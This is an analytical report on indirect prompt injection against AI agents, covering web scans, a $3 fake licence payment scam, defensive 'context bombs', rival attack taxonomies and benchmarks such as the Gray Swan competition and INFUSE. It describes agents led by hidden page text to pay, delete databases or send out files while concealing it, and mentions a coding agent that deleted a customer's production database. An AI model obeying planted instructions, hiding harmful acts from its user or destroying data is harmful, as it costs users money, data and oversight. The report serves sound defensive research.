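The 15,387 injections follow just 363 templates, and 54 of these account for 95% of the injections. One template appeared on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts, possibly because those hosts share software or belong to one operator. A filter built from the common templates would catch nearly all the injections in this collection, but an attacker could avoid it by rewording the text.

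At least 87% of the injections were invisible to a person viewing the page, mostly because they were in headers, comments or metadata. The team couldn't classify another 11% because the text was gone or the page wouldn't load when they checked in January 2026. Of the injections they could classify, 98% were hidden and the other 236 were visible.

To see how long injections last, the researchers looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Among pages with an archived copy, 93% already had an injection three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier. These figures overstate how long injections last because they cover only pages that still had one in October 2025 and leave out injections that had already disappeared. By the January check, 34% of the 4,608 injections placed in ordinary page elements were gone, for reasons such as a closed listing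 or a changed form.

### How often models followed it

The team then tested whether text like this works. They picked 100 different injections at random and had 13 models summarise the pages that contained them. The models ranged from a 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 to GPT-5.4. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs, and a person checked every result.

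| Page format | Model followed the injection | Run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot (an outline of the displayed page) | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Across all formats, models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%. Small models were the most susceptible, at 8.0% on plain text.

Many of the HTML and raw runs failed because the page was too long for the model's context window, so they don't show that the model resisted the injection. Leaving them out raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4% and the raw rate to about 0.3%, so length doesn't explain most of the gap with plain text. This correction may be too small, however, because the small models that were most likely to obey were also the most likely to fail. Converting a page to plain text usually removes comments and always removes headers, so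 some injections may never have reached the model in that format. Among those that did, the rate would be higher than 3.9%, which would widen the gap.

Khodayari and colleagues tested models with one task and no tools, not complete agents. A deployed agent may have filters that block the injected instructions, or a saved payment card that makes obeying them far more harmful.

### Google, Forcepoint and Unit 42

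Google published a similar scan in April 2026. It searched for known phrases in several monthly releases of Common Crawl, each with 2–3 billion pages. Gemini then classified each match by purpose, and people reviewed the results. The findings included pranks, advice to AI summarisers about useful context, attempts to promote a business, and requests to stay away. A small number were attempts to steal data or delete the user's files.

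Between November 2025 and February 2026, the malicious category grew by 32%. Google's post includes no counts, and a rise from 25 pages to 33 would produce the same percentage. Most of the malicious pages seemed to come from individuals experimenting or joking. Google saw little sign of the more advanced data-theft methods that researchers published in 2025, though it expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. Since Google and Khodayari's team used the same archive, their agreement isn't evidence about social media or other places the archive doesn't cover.

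The security firm Forcepoint reported its own search in the same week. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Forcepoint found one page containing a complete PayPal transaction for agents that can make payments, and another that directed them to a donation link. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling.

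Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a more determined attacker in *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026). The attacker's page was a scam advertisement for "military glasses", with a fake discount and fake comments. It contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI system that reviews advertisements to approve the ad. The attempts repeated one message in many disguises, presumably so that at least one would get through. Attackers used other pages to try to promote a site impersonating a betting company, sign the user up for a paid plan, or make an agent delete a database.

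Unit 42 rates each case's severity by what the attacker wanted, because it had little information about which attacks succeeded. A one-line hidden instruction to delete a database therefore counts as critical, even if no agent would obey it. Unit 42 concludes that these attacks are "no longer merely theoretical", but it knows of no confirmed case in which one fooled a working advertisement checker.

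The same report lists four Palo Alto products that offer protection before it describes any attacks. Vendors have a commercial reason to make a threat look urgent, so the words "critical" and "weaponized" are worth reading with care. This doesn't cast doubt on the pages' existence, especially as academic researchers found similar ones.

### A $3 payment and no known victim

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) describes the most direct attempt to take money. A site posed as the documentation for a Python library. Its hidden text told AI agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error and led them through paying for it. The key was fake. Human visitors saw a request for the same payment. Zscaler, a security company, also found a GitHub account with ten repositories linked to sites of this kind.

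Zscaler built an agent with a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit to see whether it would pay, and tested it with 26 models in an environment without real money. The agent paid when running on four of them: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text instructing models to rank it as the official source. No model accepted it as genuine when the real DeBank site was available for comparison. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake one when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source. These results support checking claims against outside evidence.

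None of this shows that an agent outside the laboratory paid anyone. The attacker's wallet had received money, but SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the payments didn't match the small sum the page requested. Zscaler suggests they may have come from earlier attacks, yet it describes its test results as "demonstrating measurable real-world impact". OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, attributes financial losses to the two campaigns, although Zscaler's report identifies nobody who lost money.

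No victim is known, but there may have been some. A scan of web pages shows only what people planted, and the evidence of harm would be in users' payment records and agents' logs, which outsiders can't see. Amit Banker, a research director at Zscaler, told SC Media that the attackers may have chosen small sums to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. An agent with $40 to spend on a lamp could lose $3 without exceeding its limit, and its owner might never notice. Confirming a victim would require a payment of the right amount, a log showing that the agent had read the page, and a user who hadn't agreed to the payment.

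### Traps set in self-defence

Suppose the lamp shop doesn't want AI agents on its site and posts a notice asking them to leave. The notice may stop an agent from finishing its task, but it isn't a trap, because it misleads nobody. Although a page has no general authority over an agent, its owner does have a say in who uses the site. A well-designed agent would treat the notice as information about the shop's policy, tell its user, and look for the lamp elsewhere.

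Unit 42's own article opens with an instruction for AI agents to treat its malicious examples as educational and not to follow them. A search for suspicious phrases might well flag this instruction because it is meant to change agents' behaviour, but it protects the agent's user.

Some sites go beyond asking. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* mentions pages that try to deter AI assistants by telling them the content is dangerous. Google found one that lured them to a second page, which sends endless text and never finishes loading. Both are traps because they deceive the agent or waste its resources. The popular request for random numbers is also a trap, even though it is made openly, because an agent that complies gives its user a useless answer.

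Site owners resort to such methods partly because AI agents don't consistently respect robots.txt, the file sites have long used to list pages that automated visitors should avoid. Khodayari and colleagues argue for machine-readable access rules that sites can enforce.

A hidden question that exposes bots is harder to classify. Of the injections, 2,499 were instructions for any AI reading them to do something recognisable, such as put a given phrase in a job application. Another 598 were honeypots, which are meant to make an agent reveal itself by an action such as contacting a particular address. The hidden question fits the definition of a trap because it makes the agent act against its user without the user knowing, even though the employer may be entitled to ask for applications written by people. It can also catch people, such as a blind applicant who answers the question because a screen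 reader read it out.

The clearest defensive traps target agents that are carrying out attacks. In July 2026, *Context bombs*, from Tracebit, a security company that sells decoys, described a short text that stops an attacking agent by triggering its model's safety training. The text is planted in a fake secret, such as a password. In 152 simulated attacks with five models, it reduced the share of attacks that gained complete control of a cloud account from 36% to 1%. Claude Opus 4.8 gained administrator access in 93% of its runs without the text and in none with it.

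In October, Tracebit tested nine techniques, including deceptive documents and false leads designed to waste an intruder's time, on seven models (Tracebit, *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*). The techniques cut the success of attacks by up to 91% and made a successful attack 23 times as expensive (Townsend, 2026, *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*). All these results come from a company testing its own kind of product.

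Unit 42's severity scale classes almost the same method as an attack. It gives a medium rating to deliberately triggering an assistant's safety filters so that the assistant refuses to process a page. The model responds the same way in both cases, but the cases differ in whose agent it is and what it was doing on the page.

### Intent, effect or consent

Franklin and colleagues define a trap by what its content is designed to do. Tracebit's decoys meet that definition, even though Tracebit's motive is good.

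It's often hard to tell what an injection is for, though. Khodayari's reviewers read every kind of injection they found and couldn't determine the purpose of 2,632 of them.

Effect is easier to observe, but it is a poor basis for defining a trap. Models ignored the injections in most of the test runs, so a definition based on effect would exclude most of the traps on the web, including a payment scam that no agent fell for. It would also include a badly labelled tooltip that accidentally costs someone $9. Effect matters when deciding how much a victim should recover, but a failed trap is still worth removing.

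Consent could mean the site's permission for the agent to be there or the user's permission for what the agent does. Both help to decide whether a trap is justified, but neither determines whether something is a trap, because an intruder's agent can be trapped just as a customer's can. An agent that has broken into a cloud account, for example, has no permission to be there. Few innocent visitors will open a fake password, although a company's own coding agent might while looking for a real one.

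The owner of a public web page can't choose its readers in that way. Text meant to spoil a scraper's data also reaches an assistant summarising the page for someone who can't see it, even though the owner may object only to the scraper.

Some of the injections in the study were instructions to delete files or databases. A site owner's right to turn a scraper away doesn't include a right to destroy its operator's data, and the agent that follows the instructions may be a user's shopping agent rather than a scraper.

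It therefore makes sense to keep defining a trap by its setter's intent to mislead or exploit an agent, whether or not the setter means to do wrong. Whether the trap is justified is a separate question that depends on who is likely to encounter it and how much damage it could do.

### Who is responsible for the payment?

The framework proposes applying the test of intent in law as well. Regulation would separate active traps from passive adversarial examples, which an agent merely misreads. A site that deliberately uses its content to take over a visiting agent would be treated as carrying out a cyberattack rather than just hosting a page.

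They use the term "Accountability Gap" for the open question of who is responsible for what a compromised agent does. If such an agent commits a financial crime, the law doesn't yet settle how to divide liability between the agent's operator, the model's provider and the domain's owner. They expect regulated industries to need an answer before fully adopting agents.

Blame is hard to assign in the $3 scam that Zscaler described. The person who set the trap is the most obviously at fault, but may be anonymous and in another country. The operator gave the agent a payment tool with no spending limit or approval step. The provider supplied a model that paid when most others didn't, though it might reply that it never promised the model would be safe with a payment tool. If nobody can find the scammer and neither company accepts responsibility, the user bears the loss.

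The framework's three parties also leave out anyone who writes text on a domain they don't own. Such people wrote about one in five of the injections in Common Crawl. A shop that hosts a malicious review is in a different position from one that wrote it, particularly if the host had no reason to know what the review contained. The framework also omits the user, who may have switched off an approval step that would have stopped the payment.

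A rule based on intent also gives trap-setters an excuse. Someone who posts an instruction to delete files could claim it was a joke, and Google's findings suggest that this would sometimes be true. A court could instead ask what a reasonable site owner would expect to happen if an agent obeyed. That standard would cover the reckless joke but not the polite notice. It would be hard to apply to the request for random numbers, which is harmless to most visitors but might ruin the work of a few.

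## Whether the categories hold up against other ways of sorting attacks

A good taxonomy makes clear where each attack belongs, covers every known attack, and helps people test or defend a system. These aims can conflict. A single category called "attacks" would be clear and complete but useless, while categories detailed enough to suggest a defence may overlap.

### One comment, two categories

Suppose the code of a lamp shop's page contains a comment with instructions for visiting agents to send a file from the user's computer to an outside address. The user never sees the comment, so its delivery makes it a content injection trap, aimed at perception. If it works, the agent sends out private data, so its effect also makes it a behavioural control trap, aimed at action.

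Franklin and colleagues accept that the categories overlap, and so does their evidence. They support both of these categories with WASP and with a 2024 experiment in which a single altered image made a model comply with many harmful requests. They also distinguish embedded jailbreaks from hidden code by describing the jailbreaks as ordinary, visible elements, but some of their evidence for embedded jailbreaks comes from tests that often planted the instructions in hidden or auxiliary parts of a page.

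The categories overlap because they sort attacks by different properties. Content injection is defined by how the attacker conceals the text, behavioural control by what the agent ends up doing, systemic traps by how many agents are involved, and human-in-the-loop traps by who is finally misled. A single attack can be classified by each of these properties, so the framework can't place every attack in exactly one category.

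It works better as a set of labels, because each label can mark a step that the attack depends on. For the hidden comment,

P(success) = P(received) × P(followed, if received) × P(file sent, if followed).

The perception label points to the first step, where a builder can strip comments from the page before the model receives it. That stops this attack, but the attacker can then move the sentence into a visible paragraph. The action label points to the last step, where a rule outside the model can block file transfers wherever the sentence is, though the agent might still follow a planted instruction to do something else. A defender who used only one category could miss one of these controls.

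The labels are less helpful for the middle step, where the agent treats a page's text as an order. Indirect prompt injection relies on this fault, but the framework has no single category for it. Franklin and colleagues describe content injection traps as carriers of such injections and behavioural control traps as explicit commands, so training a model to ignore orders from web pages defends against parts of both categories.

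### Sorting by mechanism

The main rival taxonomy, from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of sources up to July 2026, has a class for this fault. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues screened 186 sources and kept 98, including research papers, security advisories and incident reports. They extracted 284 distinct attacks and gave each one a single class, based on the main process by which the attack compromises the agent.

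| Class | Attacks | What decides the class |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and action-layer attacks | 70 | The attacker manipulates a tool or its description |
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | 57 | The agent treats outside data as instructions |
| Skills and supply chain | 51 | The attack depends on a compromised reusable component |
| Memory and retrieval poisoning | 34 | The attack depends on corrupted stored information |
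| Computer-use and coding-agent attacks | 24 | The attacker exploits how the agent runs code or operates a computer |
| Backdoors | 19 | A trigger activates something the attacker implanted earlier |
| Multi-agent attacks | 18 | The attack depends on agents interacting |
| Goal, task and planning manipulation | 11 | The attacker alters the agent's goals, plan or record of the task |

The hidden comment belongs to the prompt injection class. The other facts about it go into separate fields:

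- **Delivery channel:** a web page.
- **Activation:** as soon as the agent processes the page.
- **Abused capability:** reading and sending files.
- **Objective:** theft of a private file.
- **Persistence:** none.

If the comment instead planted a false memory that misdirected the agent a month later, the attack would belong to the memory class, because it couldn't work without the stored note.

These rules give each attack a clearer place, but people applying them still disagree. Two coders classified the attacks independently. On the 159 attacks that both had recorded and classified, they chose the same class for 125, or 79%. A statistic called kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

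κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here κ was 0.75, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 14%. This κ leaves out disagreements over what counts as a separate attack. Of the 367 different records the coders produced between them, only 164 appeared on both lists.

In one disputed case, which resembles the hidden comment, an attacker had implanted a backdoor that took effect when the agent used a tool. One coder filed it under tools, where the harm appeared, and the other under backdoors, where the attack began. The team chose backdoors because its rule is to classify an attack by its cause. Franklin and colleagues have no such rule for choosing between perception and action.

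Even so, not all eight classes describe a mechanism. "Computer-use and coding-agent attacks" refers to the kind of agent attacked, and "skills and supply chain" refers to the route the attack takes. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular job. A malicious instruction in a skill may exploit the same fault as the hidden comment, but it belongs to a different class if the attack depends on the package.

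The scheme also has no separate field for concealment. It could record a hidden comment and a visible sentence the same way if both contained a request for the same file, although an agent that works from screenshots would receive only the visible sentence.

### What the two schemes leave out

Tool attacks and supply-chain attacks make up 121 of the 284 attacks (43%) in the review, but the DeepMind framework has no named type for either. Its definition of a trap covers any "digital resource", so a malicious tool description or skill file could qualify, but a builder using the six categories as a checklist might overlook them. This gap is serious for an agent that installs new tools and less so for one that only browses.

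Truong-Le and colleagues warn that their counts reflect what researchers have written about, and that several attacks can come from one source, so the 43% isn't a share of real attacks. The framework excludes backdoors in a model's weights by design, because it defines traps as working through the agent's environment.

Traps that waste a single agent's effort don't clearly fit any of the six categories. For example, Zhan and colleagues' maze of fake papers can use up an agent's time without making it believe anything false or misuse its access. Franklin and colleagues mention exhausted computing resources only as a possible result of other traps, although some site owners already use endless pages against agents.

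The review also has gaps. It excludes attacks whose only effect is an undesirable text response, so a distorted summary doesn't count, even if it leads the reader to buy the wrong product. A false promise of a refund also fits poorly, because it misleads the agent without telling it to do anything, and Schlichtkrull's four axes describe such lies better.

The review also has no class for deceiving the human supervisor, and mentions misleading explanations mainly as a reason approval can fail. A false signal that sends thousands of agents to the same shop at once would be hard to place too, since the agents may never communicate. Some of these differences arise because Truong-Le and colleagues left out speculation with no concrete attack path, while Franklin and colleagues included threats they expect to emerge later.

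The six categories therefore cover a wider range of harm from web pages than the review does, but the review is more complete on the tools and software that an agent installs.

### Sorting by intended failure or by setting

In September 2026, Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLSD*, also presented a taxonomy based on the part of the agent's loop that a trap targets. Their main label, though, is the failure that the trap is meant to cause:

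- **Goal hijack** draws the agent towards a decoy objective.
- **False authority** makes a misleading hint look official.
- **False validation** makes a wrong answer look confirmed.
- **Exploration bait** advertises a tempting dead end.
- **Time sink** creates pointless extra work.

Separate labels record where the trap appears (such as in a code comment or visible text) and what it points to (such as a fake page or file).

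Each security agent in this study tries to break into a practice website with a deliberate weakness and find a secret string called a flag. The researchers compared runs on the original site with runs on a copy with one added trap. The weakness and the route to the flag stayed the same, so the researchers could attribute a consistent change in the agent's performance to the trap.

Six models captured 41% of the flags on 11 sites without traps. The researchers then tested 14 traps on the three strongest models they ran on their own hardware, and a smaller set of traps on GPT-5. Goal hijacks and exploration bait reduced captures the most. They cut GPT-OSS 120B's captures by roughly half to two-thirds, while Gemma-4 31B lost almost none.

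Even when the agents found the flag, the traps typically added about 20 turns and 2,000 tokens of reasoning. A test that recorded only success or failure would have missed this extra work, which is a good argument for giving wasted effort its own category.

The hidden comment would be a goal hijack in a code comment. The scheme has no label for the stolen file, because the study measures lost flags, wrong answers and wasted effort, not data theft. In principle, separate labels can show whether a trap works because of its content or its location. But five families and at least five locations give at least 25 combinations, and the study had only 14 traps, just one of which used false authority.

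*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for protecting agents and a test that sorts threats first by whether they occur in a web page, an application or an operating system. The test has 332 scenarios, with threats such as visual deception, forged text and interaction traps. Each scenario shows the agent an image of its environment. A comment in a page's code wouldn't appear in that image, so the test better suits agents that work from screenshots.

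The SAFEFLOW defence, like Microsoft's FIDES, labels information by source, so it doesn't depend on identifying the type of threat. An agent can read content from a less trusted source but can't act on it until a separate verifier approves. If the verifier judged correctly, this would stop the hidden comment from causing a file transfer, whichever category the comment belonged to.

### The lists that security organisations use

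OWASP sorts attacks by risk. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), published in December 2025, lists the ten main risks for agents and links most of them to known incidents or demonstrated attacks. The ten are goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply-chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, memory poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust, and rogue agents. In September 2026 the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) released a standard for controlling agents and a new edition of its separate list for language-model applications.

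This list has the same overlap problem as the DeepMind framework. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use EchoLeak, in which a hidden prompt made Microsoft's Copilot leak data, as their example of goal hijack, so the hidden comment would fall under goal hijack. But the hidden comment also makes an agent misuse tools it has permission to use, as in the tool misuse example in *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), where an agent is tricked into using such tools to delete records and send data out.

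OWASP's list covers accidents as well as attacks. Its example of a rogue agent is a coding agent from the software company Replit that invented a maintenance task and then deleted a customer's production database. No attacker was involved, so this was not a trap, but such an accident can do as much damage as an attack.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, sorts attacks by what the attacker is trying to do. The July 2026 version of its *ATLAS* (2026) lists 16 such aims, called tactics, including reconnaissance, initial access and exfiltration, along with specific techniques. Under these definitions, the hidden comment would probably involve two tactics in sequence, as the attacker first gains access through the page and then steals the file. It can fit both tactics because each describes a different stage of the attack.

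ATLAS also rates the evidence for each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. Similar ratings would improve the DeepMind framework, whose summary table does not show that memory attacks have been tested while market cascades are largely theoretical.

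A taxonomy from the American standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks on machine learning in general by the type of learning method, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to the OECD's summary, a goal is the property an attacker wants to violate, which can be availability, integrity or privacy. The hidden comment is an indirect prompt injection that violates privacy. Vassilev, the taxonomy's lead author, says its new index allows precise references to attacks and mitigations and should help companies build products that check compliance.

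In 2025, Microsoft's AI red team published a taxonomy of the ways an agent system can fail. Franklin and colleagues cite its finding that an attacker who manipulates an agent's memory may be able to steal data repeatedly.

These lists cover many of the same concerns, but they are not independent. OWASP's expert review board included Vassilev and two leaders of Microsoft's red team, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues note that Microsoft's taxonomy refers to OWASP's earlier work. The similarity between the lists is therefore weak evidence that attacks fall naturally into these groups.

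### Builders, researchers and risk owners

Sorting attacks by component suits people who build agents, because page conversion, memory, tools and approval screens are separate parts of a product, and a category can show which part needs work. If hidden text reaches the model, the team responsible for page conversion has something to fix, whatever instructions the text contained. But when an attack passes through several teams' parts, each team may expect another to stop it.

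Sorting by mechanism suits research on defences, because a defence that stops an injection on a web page is more likely to stop one in an email if both exploit the same fault. Truong-Le and colleagues recorded 660 pairings of an attack with a safeguard that a source had linked to it. Researchers had directly tested only 278 of these, and found strong protection in 32, partial protection in 107 and limited protection in 139.

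Of the 452 safeguards in the review, 247 aim to prevent an attack and 141 to detect one, but only 16 repair the damage or help an organisation recover. If the hidden comment gets an agent to send a file, blocking later transfers won't retrieve it.

Attacks that share a mechanism can still succeed at different rates. Agents in the TRAP benchmark clicked planted buttons far more often than planted links, so a defence tested only against links might look much better than it is.

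Sorting attacks by harm suits a risk manager at a bank or shop, who needs to know whether an attack can take customers' money or data. The loss may be the same whether the instruction came from a web page, an email or a faulty tool. StakeBench's grouping by victim serves this purpose well. But knowing the harm helps little in choosing a fix, because each of those routes needs a different control.

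The six categories are therefore most useful as a checklist for people building agents. They cover false information and attacks on the human supervisor, which the mechanism-based review largely neglects. They are a poor basis for counting attacks, because the hidden comment fits two categories and would be counted twice. They could also mislead a tester who tried each category separately, because attacks can be combined. Six categories make 15 possible pairs, and Franklin described the range of possible attacks as "combinatorial", according to The Decoder.

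An incident report could avoid these problems by recording every category that applies, along with the mechanism and the harm. It would then list the hidden comment as an injection that passes through perception and action and steals a file. This takes more work than choosing one label, and each extra field gives coders another chance to disagree. In Truong-Le and colleagues' review, coders agreed much less often on which part of the system a safeguard protects (41% of the time) than on an attack's main class.

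## How the categories match existing tests and red-teaming

In March 2026, Franklin and colleagues warned that many of their categories had no standardised benchmark, so nobody could know how well agents in use resisted those traps. Researchers have published many tests since, but most still measure one kind of attack, in which planted text makes an agent do something its user didn't authorise. The table rates each category's coverage as good, partial or absent.

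| Category | Public benchmarks | March 2026 competition | Developers' headline results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Partial: many tests of planted text and pop-ups, few of cloaking or altered media | Partial: planted text, with no comparison of hidden and visible versions | Partial: injections in browsers and on screens |
| Semantic manipulation | Partial: dark patterns, sales techniques, poisoned search results | Absent | Absent |
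| Cognitive state | Partial: separate tests of false memories and poisoned documents | Absent | Absent |
| Behavioural control | Good: AgentDojo, WASP, TRAP, StakeBench | Good | Good |
| Systemic | Absent: only separate simulations | Absent | Absent |
| Human-in-the-loop | Absent: only studies of ordinary supervision | Partial: most attacks had to stay hidden from the user | Partial: Anthropic's test of approval requests |

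The last column covers the results that companies highlight, so it may miss smaller tests.

The warning is still accurate for systemic and human-in-the-loop traps. Behavioural control traps already had benchmarks when the paper came out, including WASP, which the paper cites. Semantic manipulation and cognitive state traps have tests but no common standard. DECEPTICON, CAVEAT and the drift rate measure different things, so developers can't compare their scores. AgentDojo comes closest to a standard for planted instructions, because other teams reuse its tasks and measures.

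The gaps probably exist partly because some categories are harder to test. A program can easily check whether an agent deleted a file. A memory test has to continue into a later conversation, a systemic test requires a population of agents, and a test of human supervisors requires people who don't know when the attack will come.

Test coverage is uneven even for planted instructions. Dziemian and colleagues compared eight earlier agent-security benchmarks, six of which tested indirect injection. Only two of the eight covered agents that operate a computer through its screen, none covered coding agents, and none checked whether the attack stayed hidden from the user.

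### The March 2026 competition

Gray Swan's three-week public competition, which offered $40,000 in prizes, covered all three of these gaps. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it and helped design the scenarios. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, mostly from 2025, and succeeded 8,648 times.

Of the 41 scenarios, 18 were for agents with specialised tools, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that work from screenshots. In each, a user had already given the agent a harmless task. The participant wrote text for one place that an outsider might control, such as an email, an advertisement on a web page or a comment in some code. The participant was trying to make the agent take a particular harmful action, which always resembled its ordinary work. For example, a coding agent fixing a bug might add a security hole.

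In 32 scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final message on up to three criteria, always including whether it concealed the attack and the harmful act. Each score had to be above 7 out of 10. The other nine scenarios used only one of the checks.

The second check matters because a user who reads "I have also forwarded your contract" can still react. It also lowers the success rate:

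success rate = share of attempts that cause the harmful act × share of those that stay concealed.

About 16% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro caused the harmful act, and 53% of those stayed concealed, for an overall rate of 8.5%, the highest in the competition. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5%. Only 24% of its harmful acts stayed concealed, so about 2% of attempts must have caused a harmful act. Without the second check, Gemini's rate would have roughly doubled and Opus's roughly quadrupled.

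Attacks succeeded most often overall against agents with specialised tools (4.8%), followed by agents that work from screenshots (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). The screenshot scenarios are the closest to ordinary web browsing, and models differed most there, with rates of 1.1% for Opus 4.5 and 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models had higher rates in these scenarios than with specialised tools. Three models couldn't process images and skipped the screenshot scenarios, so the averages for the three settings don't cover the same models.

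More capable models weren't reliably safer. Across the models, the correlation between scores on a difficult science test and attack success was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant.

### What the attackers could see

Participants knew which action they had to cause, and could read the conversation and see which tools the agent had already used. Someone who plants a review in a lamp shop would usually know none of this. This matters because agents in WASP and TRAP were much more likely to follow an injection that referred to the user's task.

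Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to single-turn attacks, which is too strong. The rates include failed experiments by beginners, so an expert could succeed more often per attempt. Most scenarios would also have counted an attack as a failure if the agent mentioned it afterwards, which may not matter to a thief who needs only one payment. But the tests may have made the models look more vulnerable than they are in use, because most ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. When the team later compared two versions of Kimi K2, the version that reasoned resisted slightly more attacks.

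Attackers kept succeeding against every model at a fairly steady pace throughout the competition, so they hadn't run out of working attacks when it ended. However, some later successes reused earlier ideas.

### Attacks that carry over to other models

The team then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. Most of these rates are far higher than in the competition because every rerun attack had already worked at least once.

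Attacks carried over mainly from stronger models to weaker ones. Those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44–81% of the time, but none that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Testers who collect attacks on a weak open model, which is cheap to do, will therefore underestimate the danger to a strong one. The 2.5% figure for Opus is subject to the same underestimation, since only 44 of the 2,679 attacks had originally beaten it.

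A successful attack didn't always work again on the same model. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked when repeated. So running each attack once gives a noisy measure, especially when a test includes only a few attacks.

### INFUSE: the same runs scored in two ways

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), published in October, tests agents that work through a computer's command line. It plants instructions in places such as files, settings and program output while the agent works on one of 40 long tasks, such as fixing or deploying software. The 56 attack scenarios include stealing passwords, damaging files and creating administrator accounts. All of them target action, so INFUSE adds depth to the category that existing tests already cover best.

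The researchers tested 19 models with 26,220 attacks, with no defences in place, and scored each run in two ways. GPT-4o-mini read the record of the run and judged whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions, and fixed rules checked for concrete traces, such as a changed password file. The average success rate was 19.6% according to GPT-4o-mini and 15.4% according to the rules.

| Model | Success, judged by a model | Success, judged by rules |
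|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 41.9% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8% | 27.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.9% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% |

The two methods rank the models' safety differently, though the gap between their averages looks modest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest rate of all 19 models on one measure and the seventh lowest on the other. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading its 3.2% rate as resistance, because a spending limit cut many of its runs short.

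Neither score is clearly correct. When people labelled a sample of the runs, GPT-4o-mini's labels agreed only moderately with theirs (κ = 0.53), and it tended to miss successful attacks. Labels from a panel of three models agreed much more closely with the human labels (κ = 0.92). Rules are consistent, but they find only the traces they were written to detect.

GPT-5's results show why tests should check for concealment separately. The model often treated planted instructions as a necessary part of the job and carried them out alongside the user's request. It completed the user's task in 94% of attacked runs, so most users would have had little reason to look further.

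The software around a model also affects the result. The researchers took 456 attacks that had worked in their test set-up and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two widely used coding products. Of these, 102 (22%) worked again. The software probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the competition's reruns showed that some attacks fail when repeated even under identical conditions.

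### The browser benchmark of June 2026

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban) tests whether attacks from earlier papers still work on newer models. Saban rewrote the published techniques by hand and tried them on eight purpose-built websites, including a bank, a shop and an email service. Of the 793 test runs, 564 were simple one-step tests on two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. About 6.5% of these attacks succeeded, mostly by convincing the agent that its task was already complete.

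None of 140 attacks on longer tasks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Saban initially counted two other attacks as successes, but excluded them because the correct answer to their banking task changed during the experiment. In a smaller test, Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack even with standing instructions to follow any notices on the page, so its resistance came from training and didn't depend on a warning.

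The same two models did far worse as coding agents when the attack was in a skill file. On Sonnet 4.6, one hand-written method succeeded in all 40 runs, while two others succeeded in none of 80. On GPT-5.4, the best method succeeded in 79 of 100 runs. Saban concludes that developers have trained their models mainly against browser attacks, the kind researchers test most often.

That may be right, but the comparison doesn't establish it. A skill file exists to give an agent instructions, so the agent has more reason to obey it than to obey a web page. Also, a program judged the browser attacks, while a language model judged the coding ones. Coding agents were the hardest to attack in the March competition, but the planted text was in places such as comments and settings files. A single rate for "coding agents" would hide the difference between those attacks and attacks through skill files.

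### Can anyone repeat the earlier results?

Saban also audited six earlier studies of attacks on computer-using agents, including WASP and TRAP, whose headline success rates went as high as 98%. Saban concludes that for four of the six, the model tested is no longer available and the researchers never released the exact attack text. But the paper's own table lists only two results as impossible to reproduce and the other four as at least partly reproducible.

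The problem also affected the audit, because Anthropic withdrew Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind some of the best-known results, before Saban could test it as planned.

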